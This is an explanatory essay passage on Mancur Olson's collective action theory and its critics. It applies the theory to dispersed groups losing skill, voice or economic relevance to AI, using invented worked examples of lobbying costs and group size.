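# Olson's logic of collective action and the dispersed victims of AI

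## Why correcting policy by small steps needs organized interests

In 1965, the American economist Mancur Olson set out the logic of collective action, a theory of why people who share an interest often fail to organize for it. It helps explain how a handful of manufacturers can win a tariff that costs millions of shoppers money, and why the shoppers rarely do anything about it. Many of the people who stand to lose from artificial intelligence are more like the shoppers than the manufacturers. There are a lot of them, they mostly don't know each other, and no existing body speaks for them.

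That matters because governments mostly don't reliably spot harm for themselves. Democracies tend to change policy in small steps and correct mistakes after somebody complains. A respectable body of thought holds that this is a good way to govern, but it depends heavily on somebody complaining.

### Lindblom's watchdogs

Charles Lindblom (1917–2018), a Yale political scientist trained as an economist, made the classic case for small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He observed that officials rarely survey all the options and instead compare the present policy with a few slightly different alternatives. He thought this was the right approach. Both American parties of his day favored unemployment compensation and argued only over the level of benefits, so studying a radical replacement would have wasted an official's time. Officials can also predict the results of a small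 change much better than those of a large one.

The alternative to small steps was a comprehensive overview of every goal and consequence, which Lindblom considered beyond human ability. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, used the federal budget as an example. The document ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings behind it, and he doubted that any person or committee could make the comparisons a real overview would require. Even if officials could make them, they would not know what to aim at, because citizens disagree about goals and elections give them few detailed instructions. Voting for a candidate does not mean endorsing each of the candidate's positions, and most budget choices never come up in a campaign. Officials therefore have to learn in some other way that a policy is hurting someone.

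Lindblom conceded that an official who looks at only a few consequences of a policy will miss others, some of them important. His answer was a division of labor, in which another agency or an outside group makes it its main business to deal with what the first agency neglects. It can repair the damage afterward or anticipate and prevent it. His example was the distribution of income in the United States. No part of the government took charge of it as a whole, but farm groups, labor unions, school boards, tax authorities and the government agencies responsible for housing, health, highways and the police each influenced part of it, and a problem that one of them overlooked became central for another. Small steps make this easier because, when every decision stays close to known policy, a group can better predict its rivals' next move and more easily undo any harm.

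In *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965), Lindblom described partisan mutual adjustment, a process in which groups with different aims make policy by bargaining with and reacting to one another, without a central plan. According to Wikisum's study notes on the book, the participants don't need a coordinator, a dominant common purpose or a full set of rules. In a talk that Ted Kolderie wrote up in *Two Different Ways of Doing Something* (1983), Lindblom compared the process to a busy sidewalk, where people walking fast toward each other adjust their paths and avoid colliding. The comparison is a little too favorable to politics. Walkers can see everyone on the sidewalk and will collide with people they ignore, but a group can be missing from a policy dispute altogether, so the others don't have to adjust to it.

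A preference for marginal changes need not be conservative, though some critics took it that way. As Hans Blokland points out in Social Science Works' profile *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, it implies nothing about how fast the changes should follow one another or in which direction. The more serious worry is about who takes part. Lindblom wrote in his 1959 article that "Almost every interest has its watchdog", but he immediately added that he was making his case "without claiming that every interest has a sufficiently powerful watchdog".

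Lindblom's qualification is about how strong the watchdogs are. Apart from the word "almost", he hardly qualifies the claim that they exist. He bases that claim on two features of American society: individuals are free to combine in pursuit of nearly any interest they share, and government agencies are sensitive to the groups that result. But the freedom to combine is a legal fact, and whether people use it is a separate question. Lindblom moves from the freedom to its use within two sentences.

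Lindblom did see that bargaining could be lopsided. In Blokland's example of a dispute over the future of livestock farming, the environment and the animals may have too little protection. On Lindblom's view, the government should then strengthen the groups that represent them. This remedy is sensible, but it still needs an official who has noticed the imbalance and has some reason to care.

### Truman's potential groups

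In *The Governmental Process* (1951), the political scientist David Truman had already offered a reason to expect watchdogs to appear. Jack Walker summarizes the mechanism in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983). When an economic or political change disturbs people's lives, they begin to talk to one another, discover that they share a problem, and form an association if they feel strongly enough about it. The new association unsettles other people, who organize in turn, and this continues until the sides reach a balance.

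Truman also thought that a group could have influence before it organized. His "potential groups" are people who share an interest and would organize if someone seriously threatened it. Politicians know this and try not to provoke them. If manufacturers demanded an outrageous tariff, consumers would presumably form a lobby to fight it, and that prospect keeps the manufacturers' demands within bounds. Many members of the manufacturers' own group would object too, since they are also consumers, churchgoers, and members of other groups with other interests.

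Truman's and Lindblom's accounts are reassuring when combined. Together they imply that policy moves in small steps, a step that hurts people provokes them to organize, and the next step repairs the damage. In Truman's account, people may not even have to organize, as long as officials believe they could.

### Olson's objection

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) disputed the middle of this chain. He denied that sharing an interest gives each individual a reason to contribute to pursuing it.

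Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) uses the example of a farmer. Everyone who grows a certain crop would gain from a tariff on imports, because it would raise the crop's price. A farm organization lobbies for the tariff and asks each grower for dues. If the tariff passes, a grower sells at the higher price whether he paid or not. If it fails, his dues would almost certainly not have saved it. Either way, he does better to keep his money. The other growers can all reason the same way, and the organization goes without funds even though they all want the tariff. Ignorance and apathy can make the problem worse, but Olson says explicitly that it arises even when everybody in the industry is absolutely convinced of the tariff's benefits.

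A tariff of this kind is a collective good, meaning a benefit that, once provided, reaches every member of a group whether or not they paid for it. The term doesn't imply approval, and it always refers to a particular group. The tariff is a collective good for the growers, and its repeal would be one for the people who buy the crop. A grower who receives the higher price but leaves the dues to others is free riding, which doesn't mean that he is lazy, only that he benefits from a collective good without helping to pay for it.

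Olson argued that in a large organization a rational farmer will not pay, even if he can see that the organization would collapse and nobody would get the tariff if everyone refused. Nobody notices one missing payment, so the farmer's choice does not lead others to refuse or to pay. Olson compared him to a small firm in a competitive market. All the firms would gain if the industry produced less and the price rose, but a firm that cuts only its own output does not change the price and sells less.

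Another reply is that people support causes out of loyalty or conviction. Olson answered with the example of the state, which can appeal to patriotism, a common culture and the usefulness of law and order, yet still has to collect taxes by compulsion. He wrote that no major state in modern history had managed to live on voluntary contributions. The comparison is suggestive but limited, because a lobby costs far less than an army and can get by on gifts from a small share of its sympathizers. Olson himself said his argument applied less strongly to small groups and to groups that can reward or penalize members individually.

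Olson used the history of unions to argue against Truman in particular. If hardship and upheaval produced associations, the big British unions should have appeared during the Industrial Revolution, and American unions should have grown fastest in the turmoil after the Civil War or between 1929 and 1933. In fact, the big British unions date from the calmer years after 1850, and American unions grew most before and during the two world wars. This evidence is weaker than it looks, as Olson partly admitted, because British law banned unions for part of the earlier period. His objection to the method seems stronger. When a threatened group fails to organize, a believer in potential groups can always reply that the threat was not serious or that the group had no real interest at stake, so it is hard to see what observation would count against the theory.

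Truman and Olson may disagree less than they appear to, and Walker suggests in a footnote that the contradiction could be illusory. One way to reconcile them is to say that Truman's disturbances create grievances, and Olson explains why a grievance is often not enough to make people organize.

Olson's argument damages Lindblom's picture because only some groups can organize. If none could, every side would be equally silent and the picture would survive in a way. Political scientists distinguish concentrated interests, where the stakes are large for each of a few people, from diffuse interests, where the stakes are small for each of many. Concentrated interests are much easier to organize. Olson quotes the political scientist V. O. Key, who wrote that the lobbyists for electrical utilities were "eternally on the job" while hardly anyone lobbied for the people who paid the electricity bills.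 Mutual adjustment still goes on under these conditions, but only among the groups that have organized, so policy can keep moving by small, apparently reasonable steps that mostly favor the same side.

Lindblom later gave up the idea that no group has a special advantage. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that business has a privileged position. According to Blokland, it has this position because it has superior resources and, more importantly, because governments depend on private firms for the jobs that keep voters content.

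### Three things people can lose to AI

People who stand to lose from AI face the same problem as Olson's farmer, because a rule that protected one of them would protect the others as well. The farmer wanted to gain something, while they are trying not to lose skill, voice or economic relevance.

Loss of skill means that people get worse at work they used to do well because they have handed part of it to a machine. For example, a hospital doctor who reads scans for years with an AI tool that marks suspicious areas may come to rely on the marks and get less practice without them. When the tool is down, she misses things she would once have caught. A rule requiring hospitals to set aside time for unaided reading would help her, but it would equally help every colleague who did nothing to get it.

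Loss of voice means that officials have less need to consider a citizen's wishes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. A bus driver in such a state could still vote, but the treasury would no longer depend on wages like his, and an official who ignored his letter would risk very little. This is a projection from incentives, not a description of any present government. It is part of the paper's wider argument about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them.

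Loss of relevance means that the economy stops needing what a person has to offer. For example, a graduate who trained as an accountant might never get a first job because the firms she applies to expect AI to do the junior work and have stopped training juniors. She loses the career she trained for without ever being dismissed. Kulveit and colleagues call the general pattern anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals put less into human abilities that they expect a machine to replace, even before the machine has fully arrived.

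The doctor's loss is diffuse, with a great many people each losing a modest amount. The graduate's loss is neither diffuse nor concentrated, because her stake is as large as any manufacturer's but she shares it with many strangers. Olson's view of the unemployed suggests that a large stake won't be enough to get graduates like her to organize. He observed that the unemployed also have a common interest but have not organized around it in any country. He was generalizing about the unemployed of the last century, though, and his observation may not hold for graduates shut out by AI.

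All three losses would probably arrive gradually, which makes it tempting to say that society will notice and adjust, as it has adjusted to other things. On Lindblom's own account the adjustment needs somebody to press for it. So the question is whether people who lose skill, voice or relevance to AI can become the organized interests on which correction by small steps depends. The answer may well differ from one group to another. For any particular group, six steps lead to a judgment:

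1. Calculate what one member gains by contributing, and set it against what the contribution costs.
2. Check whether the size of the group is the real obstacle, since a large group may also contain more people who are willing and able to pay.
3. Look for selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that reach only those who do, or do not, contribute.
4. Ask whether the people harmed know it and see a common cause with one another.
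5. Look for someone who will act on the group's behalf, such as a foundation with money or an organizer with a career to make.
6. Ask what the group can withhold once organized, whether labor, votes, data or consent.

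## Step one: calculate what one member gains by contributing

Olson put the farmer's reasoning into a few pages of fairly simple algebra in his book, and added a plain summary for readers who wanted to skip them. We can use the algebra to test any real group by comparing what one member would gain from a campaign with what that member would have to contribute to it.

### The model

Olson's own illustration is a group of property owners who want a tax rebate. The model has five quantities:

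- T is the amount of the collective good, here the rebate per dollar of property.
- C is the total cost of obtaining that amount, and it rises as T rises.
- Vg is what the good is worth to the whole group. If the owners have $50 million of property between them, a rebate of one cent per dollar is worth $500,000.
- Vi is what the good is worth to one member.
- Fi is that member's share of the group's gain, so Fi = Vi/Vg. The owner of a large estate has a bigger share than the owner of a cottage.

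A member who obtained the good alone would pay the whole cost and keep only his own part of the benefit. His net gain is

Ai = Vi − C

He has to decide whether to buy any of the good at all, and he comes out ahead only if Vi is greater than C. Dividing both sides by Vg gives the condition in the form Olson used:

Fi > C/Vg

A member has reason to pay the whole cost himself if his share of the group's gain is larger than the cost divided by that gain. For example, if a campaign costs a tenth of what it is worth to the group, any member who would receive more than a tenth of the gain can fund it alone and still profit.

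He also has to decide how much to buy. He keeps going as long as the next bit is worth more to him than it costs, and stops when

Fi(dVg/dT) = dC/dT

Here dVg/dT is the extra value the whole group gets from slightly more of the good, and dC/dT is the extra cost of providing it. The member counts all of the extra cost but only his own fraction of the extra value. Most of Olson's conclusions follow from that mismatch.

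### Five firms and ten million workers

In an invented example, a legislature is considering a rule on AI that would shift $1 billion from 10 million workers to five AI firms. Each worker would lose $100 and each firm would gain $200 million. Either side can spend $10 million on a campaign that moves the chance of passage by 10 percentage points in its favor.

For the five firms, a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of a $1 billion prize is worth $100 million in expectation, or $20 million each. One firm can therefore pay the whole $10 million cost itself and still expect to gain $10 million. In Olson's terms, the firm passes the test because its share of the total gain, 0.2, is larger than the ratio of the cost to that gain, 0.1.

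The workers have just as much at stake. Campaigning against the rule would save them $100 million in expectation, and if they split the bill evenly, each would pay $1 and gain $10. But nobody can offer a single worker that deal. If she contributes $10, she adds one millionth of the campaign's budget and lowers the chance of passage by one millionth of 10 percentage points. With $100 at stake, that is worth about a thousandth of a cent to her. It is worth about $100 to the workers as a whole, but almost all of that goes to other people.

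Even a large personal stake does little to make contributing worthwhile. Suppose the accounting graduate's lost career is worth $500,000 to her. Her $10 would then return five cents. On these numbers, a dollar of campaign money pays for itself only for someone with more than $100 million at stake. Each of the five firms has more than that at stake, and every graduate has far less.

The time and money a contribution takes matter as much as the stake, so someone who is helpless in a national group can still be effective in a local one. The hospital doctor doesn't have the resources for a national campaign for unaided reading time, but she might only want an hour a week of it in her own department. If getting that hour takes two awkward meetings with the head of radiology, she may well decide to go ahead.

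The history of American unions fits this. Olson points out that they began in small workplaces, in trades such as printing and shoemaking, and that viable national unions took more than half a century longer to develop. The vast steel and car factories were among the last to organize. The usual explanation is that skilled workers organize more easily and small firms had more of them. Olson weakens this explanation, without ruling it out, by noting that coal miners, who were mostly unskilled but also worked for small firms, organized long before workers at the industrial giants.

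### Why a member who pays alone stops too early

A firm that pays for the campaign alone will spend less than the five firms together would want. The table shows this by extending the invented example past the first $10 million, with each further $10 million buying a smaller change in the odds. The last column is for a firm with 60% of the prize, a case discussed later.

| Campaign money | Points added | Gain to all firms together | Gain to one of five equal firms | Gain to a firm with 60% of the prize |
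|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 10 | $100 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Second $10 million | 4 | $40 million | $8 million | $24 million |
| Third $10 million | 2 | $20 million | $4 million | $12 million |
| Fourth $10 million | 0.5 | $5 million | $1 million | $3 million |

One of five equal firms will spend $10 million on the first round, which brings it $20 million, but will refuse the second, which would bring it only $8 million. The five together would gain from the second and third rounds as well, and would do best to spend $30 million. By stopping at $10 million, they give up a further $40 million of net gain.

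The algebra gives the same result. The group does best when dVg/dT equals dC/dT, so that the last dollar spent brings the group one dollar. A member who gets a fifth of the gain stops when the last dollar spent still brings the group five dollars. The other firms won't pay for the rest, because each already benefits from what the first firm bought and would also get back only $8 million from spending the next $10 million.

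Olson compares this to sharecropping. A tenant who pays for all the fertilizer but keeps only part of the crop will use too little, since he stops when his part of the extra crop no longer covers the cost. The landlord and tenant can fix this by splitting the cost of the fertilizer in the same proportion as the crop. Likewise, if the five firms agree to each pay a fifth of every round, each pays $2 million per round and gains $8 million from the second, $4 million from the third and only $1 million from the fourth. All five then want to stop after the third round, which is best for the group. Olson showed that no other way of dividing the costs gets a voluntary group to its optimum. A trade association with dues proportional to size comes close, but its members have to negotiate that arrangement first.

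### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

The five firms are what Olson called a privileged group, meaning that at least one member gains enough to provide some of the collective good alone. They could still fail to act, because each would rather get its $20 million benefit for free than spend $10 million to secure it, and so may wait for another firm to pay. Olson thought it unlikely that they would all keep making that mistake forever. A fixed voting date gives them less time to correct it, but five firms can settle who pays in a phone call.

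Suppose the same $1 billion goes to twenty equal firms. The campaign is worth $5 million to each, so no firm will pay $10 million alone, but three firms could split the cost and all come out ahead. If all twenty share it, they pay $500,000 each, and when one drops out, the cost to every other firm rises by about $26,000. The others will notice and may stop paying too. A firm considering dropping out may foresee this and keep paying. This is an intermediate group, in which no member would provide the good alone but each member's contribution is noticeable to others. Olson's theory doesn't predict whether such a group will get its campaign, which depends on how the firms bargain.

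The workers are a latent group, one so large that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. If one worker withholds her $1, the cost to each of the others rises by a hundred-thousandth of a cent, and she knows that nobody will react to that. Olson concluded that a latent group will not provide itself with a collective good unless something else makes its members contribute, such as the rewards and penalties discussed in step three.

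What kind of group it is depends on more than the number of members. If one of the twenty firms stood to collect $400 million of the billion, the campaign would be worth $40 million to it, and the group would be privileged. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, argues that politics, technology and culture also affect how many privileged and latent groups a society has. For example, if new technology cut the cost of the same campaign to $1 million, a group of up to 99 equal firms would be privileged. The workers would remain latent, because a worker who paid the $1 million would expect to gain only $10.

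### Why large groups do worse

Olson gave three reasons why larger groups are worse at serving their own interests, and their effects add up. The first is that each member's share of the gain gets smaller. In his later dictionary entry, Olson explained that each of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit of acting for the group, and each of a million gets a millionth. A smaller share makes it less likely that anyone will act, and whoever does act will stop sooner. This reasoning assumes that each member's share shrinks as the group grows, which critics of the size claim dispute.

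Large groups are also less likely to contain a few members who could fund the campaign together and still profit. One firm is enough in the group of five, and three are enough in the group of twenty. If each worker expects to gain $10, more than a million would have to split the cost of a $10 million campaign for each to gain more than she pays. Three firms can watch one another, threaten to withdraw and negotiate a deal, but a million workers can't. No one has a reason to bargain with a worker who refuses to pay, because her refusal has no noticeable effect on anyone.

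Finally, larger groups cost more to organize. Somebody has to find the members, explain the plan, settle who pays what, collect the money and employ a staff. The workers' campaign would leave them $90 million better off, or $9 each. If it costs more than $9 to recruit each worker and collect her dues, the whole surplus disappears. Olson accepted that the cost per member may fall as a group grows, but a group has to meet some minimum cost before it gets anything, and that minimum is higher for a large group. A group that already exists for some other purpose has met much of this cost.

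Olson used American trade associations as evidence. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had found that 153 of the 421 associations in the metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. Olson took their small size as the main reason business is so much better organized than consumers or farm laborers. The figures fit the theory, but they don't show that small size led these associations to form. Firms also have more money than consumers, and they already employ people to follow legislation.

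Olson argued that this advantage belongs to single industries, and that business as a whole is a latent group like any other. The National Association of Manufacturers claimed to speak for industry in general, but about 5% of its members supplied about half of its money, and business failed to stop the growth of social-welfare laws and progressive taxes. Meanwhile, single industries kept winning tariffs and tax loopholes. Olson thought this was because an industry is usually the only organized side on a narrow question, but faces unions and other large organizations on a broad one. If he was right, AI firms should find it easier to win an obscure rule that matters mostly to them than a law that the whole country is arguing about.

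### The exploitation of the great by the small

In small groups, the member with the largest stake tends to bear more than its share of the cost. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he apologized for the word's moral overtones.

Olson illustrated this with a diagram of supply and demand. The horizontal axis measures the amount of the collective good, and the vertical axis measures money. One line shows the marginal cost, the cost of each extra unit. Two downward-sloping curves show how much each extra unit is worth to two members. The larger member has the greater demand, so its curve, Dh, lies above the smaller member's curve, Ds. The larger member buys until Dh meets the cost line, at quantity Q1. The smaller member then has Q1 as well, without paying. Another unit would cost more than it is worth to the smaller member, so that member buys nothing.

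The last column of the table shows the same thing in the invented example. Suppose that one firm stands to get $600 million of the billion and four others get $100 million each. The large firm will pay for three rounds, since even the third brings it $12 million for $10 million. The four small firms pay nothing and gain $16 million each, while the large firm bears all of the cost for 60% of the benefit. This split is less fair than when the firms were equal, but the industry as a whole is better off, because the large firm's spending on lobbying reaches the $30 million that is best for the five firms together.

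The large firm can't easily bully the others into paying. If it threatens to cut its own spending, it has more to lose than they do, and it could get little from any of them.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the idea to military alliances. They imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, each of which would buy some defense if it stood alone. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis's forces protect both. Little Atlantis then has more defense than it would have bought for itself, so it cuts its own forces to nothing. In a fuller version of the model, the free protection in effect makes Little Atlantis richer, and it spends some of that gain on defense, but Big Atlantis still pays more than its share.

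Olson and Zeckhauser looked at NATO in 1964. If they were right, members with larger economies should have spent a larger percentage of their income on defense. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%, and across the 14 members the rank correlation between size and spending was 0.49, which is moderate but statistically significant. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest rate of spending. The article suggests this was because Portugal was also using its forces to suppress an independence movement in Angola, which benefited nobody else in the alliance. The pattern seems to have faded in NATO after 1967, so it is probably safer to treat it as a tendency than as a law. Zeckhauser later pointed to a similar pattern in the oil cartel OPEC, where Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, made disproportionately deep cuts when members had to reduce production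 to keep the price high.

In a dispute over AI, silence from most of an industry is weak evidence that the industry is inactive, because one large firm may be acting for the whole industry. A large firm's efforts can sometimes help people on the losing side too. Freelance illustrators may get legal protection they never paid for through the efforts of a large stock-image company, at least while the company wants the same thing they do.

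### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation depends on some assumptions, and a group that escapes one of them may do better than the numbers suggest.

This calculation assumes that the benefit is a collective good, which means that keeping out people who haven't paid is at least impractical or too expensive. The same thing can be a collective good for some people and an ordinary purchase for others. In Olson's example, people in tall buildings along the route watch a parade for free, while people in the stands need a ticket. A law against the AI rule would protect all 10 million workers, but a settlement that compensated only those who signed up would give workers an obvious reason to sign up.

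The calculation also assumes linear returns, meaning every dollar moves the odds by the same small amount. The table already departs from this for large sums, but the worker's $10 return depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes goods that increase more or less steadily with contributions from goods that arrive all at once when contributions reach a tipping point. Suppose the workers' campaign achieves nothing until it has raised exactly $10 million. Then only the last dollar needed brings its donor any expected benefit, which is $10. With 10 million possible donors, a worker's chance of giving that dollar is normally tiny.

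An organizer might try to make every dollar decisive by announcing that the campaign will go ahead only if all 10 million workers pledge $1. Olson rejected a similar scheme that a friendly critic had suggested to him. If the organizer accepts anything less than unanimity, a worker can again leave the pledging to others. If the organizer insists on unanimity, any worker can demand a bribe for joining, and a great many may do so.

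In the model, the workers all agree on what they want, like the farmers in the tariff example. This assumption favors the workers, because members of real groups agree less and often don't know that a rule is hurting them. Step four drops this assumption.

The most important assumption is self-interest, though Olson denied that he needed it for large groups. He argued that even a farmer who put other farmers' interests ahead of his own would not cut his output to raise the price, because the sacrifice would not noticeably benefit anyone. He compared a farmer who did to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail, whom people would consider "more of a crank than a saint".

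The example suggests that Olson was wrong about this. The worker's $10 raises the expected income of the other workers by about $100 in total, though each one's share is a thousandth of a cent, too little to notice. It is therefore rational for a worker to send the money if she values a dollar of another worker's income at more than ten cents. People may well ignore benefits that nobody can notice, but that is a fact about psychology, and Olson presented his conclusion as a matter of logic. The campaign would also reach its $10 million if only one worker in ten gave $10.

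## Step two: check whether group size is the real obstacle

The five firms in step one could pay for a campaign and the ten million workers could not. A worker who gives $10 gets back a thousandth of a cent, because her return depends on her own stake and on how far $10 moves the odds. She would get back the same amount if nine million of the other workers dropped out of the example, so the difference in numbers, which Olson blamed, does not explain why the workers could not pay.

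Olson's algebra leads to the same conclusion. In his model, a member will pay for the campaign alone if their own gain exceeds its cost (Vi > C), and the number of members does not appear in that condition. Extra members make the condition harder to meet only if they reduce what each member gains or raise the cost of the campaign, which happens in some cases but not all.

### When sharing does not use up the good

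If the workers win a $1 billion compensation fund and twice as many people claim on it, each gets half as much. But under a law that stops the AI rule, a worker keeps her $100 however many others keep theirs. Economists call the fund rival and the law nonrival.

John Chamberlin argued in 1974 that Olson's claim about size holds for rival goods but fails for nonrival ones. As a group grows, each member gives less to a nonrival good, but the total still rises if people want more of the good as they get richer. In the invented example below, each member has $100 and keeps giving until the total raised equals what she has left. People behave this way if a 1% rise in the common fund is worth as much to them as a 1% rise in their own money.

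| Members | Each gives | Total raised | Best total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 4 | $20 | $80 | $200 |
| 9 | $10 | $90 | $450 |
| 99 | $1 | $99 | $4,950 |

Olson was right here that a larger group falls farther short of the best amount, but wrong that it is less likely to get even a minimal amount. The critics shouldn't make too much of this error, because even ten million members would raise less than $100 in total.

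Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, pointed out that the relevant cost is the cost to the campaigners. A tax loophole for a thousand companies costs taxpayers more than a loophole for one, but may take the same amount of lobbying. To illustrate a case where Olson is clearly right, they had to invent a rule that a university department's computer terminals must be open to all its members. Under this rule, someone who buys a $500 terminal gets a tenth of its use in a department of ten and a hundredth in a department of 100. She will buy one only if she values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department, or $50,000 in the large one.

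Few political campaigns are like that. Olson conceded in a footnote that most of the goods he meant to study cost much the same no matter how many people enjoy them, but he never worked out how this affected his claim about group size.

### Large is not the same as latent

In *Collective Action* (1982), the political scientist Russell Hardin argued that Olson had conflated two ways of classifying groups, by size and by whether any member has reason to act. According to Wikisum's notes on Hardin, the second depends on what he called k, the size of the smallest subgroup that would gain on balance even if it paid the whole cost itself. A group is privileged if k is one, intermediate if k is a little more than one, and latent if k is large.

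It is easy to work out k for the $10 million campaign in step one:

| Group | What the campaign is worth to each member | k |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal firms | $20 million | 1 |
| Twenty equal firms | $5 million | 3 |
| Graduates who each stand to lose a $500,000 career | $50,000 | 201 |
| Ten million workers who each stand to lose $100 | $10 | 1,000,001 |

The graduates' k is 201 whether there are a thousand of them or a million. That is far too high for a privileged group, but still far below the workers' k. Judged by headcount alone, a million graduates would look almost as hopeless as the workers.

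A low k does not guarantee action. Each of the 201 graduates would have to put nearly $50,000 into a gamble, and few people who haven't yet found a first job have that much. They would also have to bargain with one another, since each would rather someone else paid instead.

### Why a larger group may need fewer payers

Members of real groups differ in how much they care and how much they can spend, and this can turn size into an advantage. Oliver and Marwell imagined computer centers that want to join an international network. Only one user in 100 is keen enough, and has enough grant money, to pay the whole fee. If a group has n members and each has a probability p of being such a person, the chance that it contains at least one is

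1 − (1 − p)^n

This is about 10% for a center with ten users, about 60% for one with 100, and almost 100% for one with 1,000.

Oliver and Marwell also found that a larger group can need fewer contributors. In their example, users pool money for a $125 program and would give $5 each on average. If everyone would give exactly $5, it takes 25 people in a group of any size. But if a few would give more and many would give less, with the same average, the 15 most generous can cover the cost in a group of 100, the top nine in a group of 1,000, and the top seven in a group of 10,000. Oliver and Marwell call these people the critical mass.

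The same could happen among the ten million workers. If one worker in a million would give $1 million to fight the rule, the group would include about ten such donors, enough to fund the campaign. A group of 100,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including even one.

But no worker would give $1 million to get back the $10 she can expect. Oliver and Marwell allow for this by treating each person's willingness to give as fixed, whether it comes from self-interest, altruism or personal morality. That is a fair way to study the effect of size, but it doesn't address why anybody gives at all, which Olson thought was the hardest question. Sometimes the few who pay are patrons from outside the group (discussed in step five).

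Oliver and Marwell's field evidence is suggestive at best. They cite research finding that the size of the black population was the best predictor of riots in American cities in the 1960s, and that the number of students was the only significant predictor of demonstrations at colleges. But a bigger population will have more of most things, and these studies counted disturbances without measuring whether the group got what it wanted. The findings are still evidence against the idea that large groups can't act together at all.

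The members of the critical mass also have to be able to find one another. Rich people tend to know each other, and residents who would be harmed by a new expressway live near one another along its route. But graduates who never got a first accounting job have no shared workplace to meet in. Oliver and Marwell argue that the wealthy few get their way "not because there are few of them, but because they are wealthy", and because they are in touch with one another.

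### Accelerating returns and thresholds

In step one's table, each further $10 million bought less than the last. *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) examines how collective action depends on the production function, the relation between what people contribute and how much of the collective good they get. When returns diminish, as in that table, a critical mass tends to provide some of the good while everyone else does nothing. When returns accelerate, the critical mass can pay the start-up costs and draw in many others, but getting started may be very hard.

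Reversing the order of the rounds in step one shows the difficulty. Suppose the first $10 million adds only half a percentage point, and the next three rounds add 2, 4 and 10 points. One of five equal firms would gain $1 million from the first round, so it won't pay for that round by itself. All four rounds would cost it $40 million and bring it $33 million, so it won't pay for those either. The industry was a privileged group when returns diminished, but it no longer is. Yet if others had already spent $30 million, any one firm would pay for the last round, which would bring it $20 million. Marwell and Oliver developed the argument in a 1993 book, and it may explain why some movements seem stuck for years and then grow quickly. It changes little for the workers, since $10 returns next to nothing even in the best round.

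A threshold can change the arithmetic much more. Suppose the legislature will pass the $1 billion rule unless at least ten workers testify. Testifying costs a worker $10, and defeating the rule saves her $100. Her testimony decides the outcome only if exactly nine others testify, so it is worth going if she thinks the chance of that is at least 10%.

If 20 workers can't consult one another, the best stable outcome is for each to go with a probability of about 60%, and they then defeat the rule about 87% of the time. With ten million workers, each goes with a tiny probability and about 11 turn up on average, but they still defeat the rule about 70% of the time. In both cases it is also stable for nobody to go, because a worker who expects to be alone stays home.

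Now suppose the group is the same size as before, but the legislature wants to see 100,000 workers. The chance that any one of them makes the difference is at most about one in 800. That chance is worth 13 cents to her, so she won't spend $10 on it.

Group size still does some harm in this example, and Olson's defenders can point to a general result. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, proved that when a fixed number of identical people, at least two, must act, the best chance of success falls as the group grows. In one of their cases, where six people must act and the cost is a fifth of the benefit, success is possible only in groups of up to 22.

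*Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) lets the burden of acting vary from person to person, so a larger group has more members for whom it is close to zero. Success then depends on how quickly the number of people who must act, m, rises with the size of the group, n. Very large groups are almost certain to succeed if m rises more slowly than n^(2/3), and always fail if it rises faster. At that threshold, a group that grows a thousandfold needs about a hundred times as many people to act. A larger group therefore has an advantage if a legislator reacts to a fixed number of letters, but not if she wants to hear from a fixed percentage of the people affected.

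Battaglini and Palfrey also worked out how an organization could help without paying or punishing anyone. The organization asks who is willing to act. If too few people volunteer, it calls the plan off, and otherwise it picks exactly the number it needs at random. Nobody wastes any effort, and everyone picked knows that the plan will fail without her. People can still leave the volunteering to others, as in the pledge scheme that Olson rejected. The method can help groups of thousands a good deal, but they conclude that in societies of tens of millions it does no better than having no organization.

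### When each extra hour costs more

A company that wants more lobbying can hire another lobbyist at about the same price as the last one. A nurse who gives up one evening a month for a campaign may hardly notice, but a tenth evening will be much harder to give up. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) showed that this difference can overturn Olson's conclusion even when a group's members must split the prize.

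When the winning side shares a fixed sum equally, doubling the group halves each member's share. Each member then stops when the burden of an extra hour is half what it was at her old stopping point. If that burden rises in proportion to the hours already given, she gives half as many hours, and twice as many people produce the same total. If it rises faster, she cuts back by less than half, and the larger group gives more in total. If it rises more slowly, the larger group gives less. Olson's calculation is the extreme case in which the burden doesn't rise at all.

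Esteban and Ray expect fights over welfare or job training to involve large groups, because poorer people mostly contribute time and nobody has more than 24 hours in a day. They expect fights over tariffs or tax cuts to involve small groups that contribute money. People losing work to AI would mostly contribute time, so by this argument their large number should help them.

But this result depends on the model's assumption that the first minute of effort is no burden, so everyone gives at least a little, however small her share of the prize. Pecorino and Temimi (2008) added a small fixed cost of taking part in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, and found that large groups then go back to providing none of the good if it is rival enough. Some fixed cost seems hard to avoid in practice, since even signing an online petition means finding it and reading it.

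### What the laboratory tests found

Economists usually test these ideas with a public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common account. Every dollar in the account pays the same amount to every player, including those who put in nothing. That amount is the marginal per capita return. If a player starts with z and contributes b, and the return is α, she ends up with

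(z − b) + α × (everyone's contributions added together)

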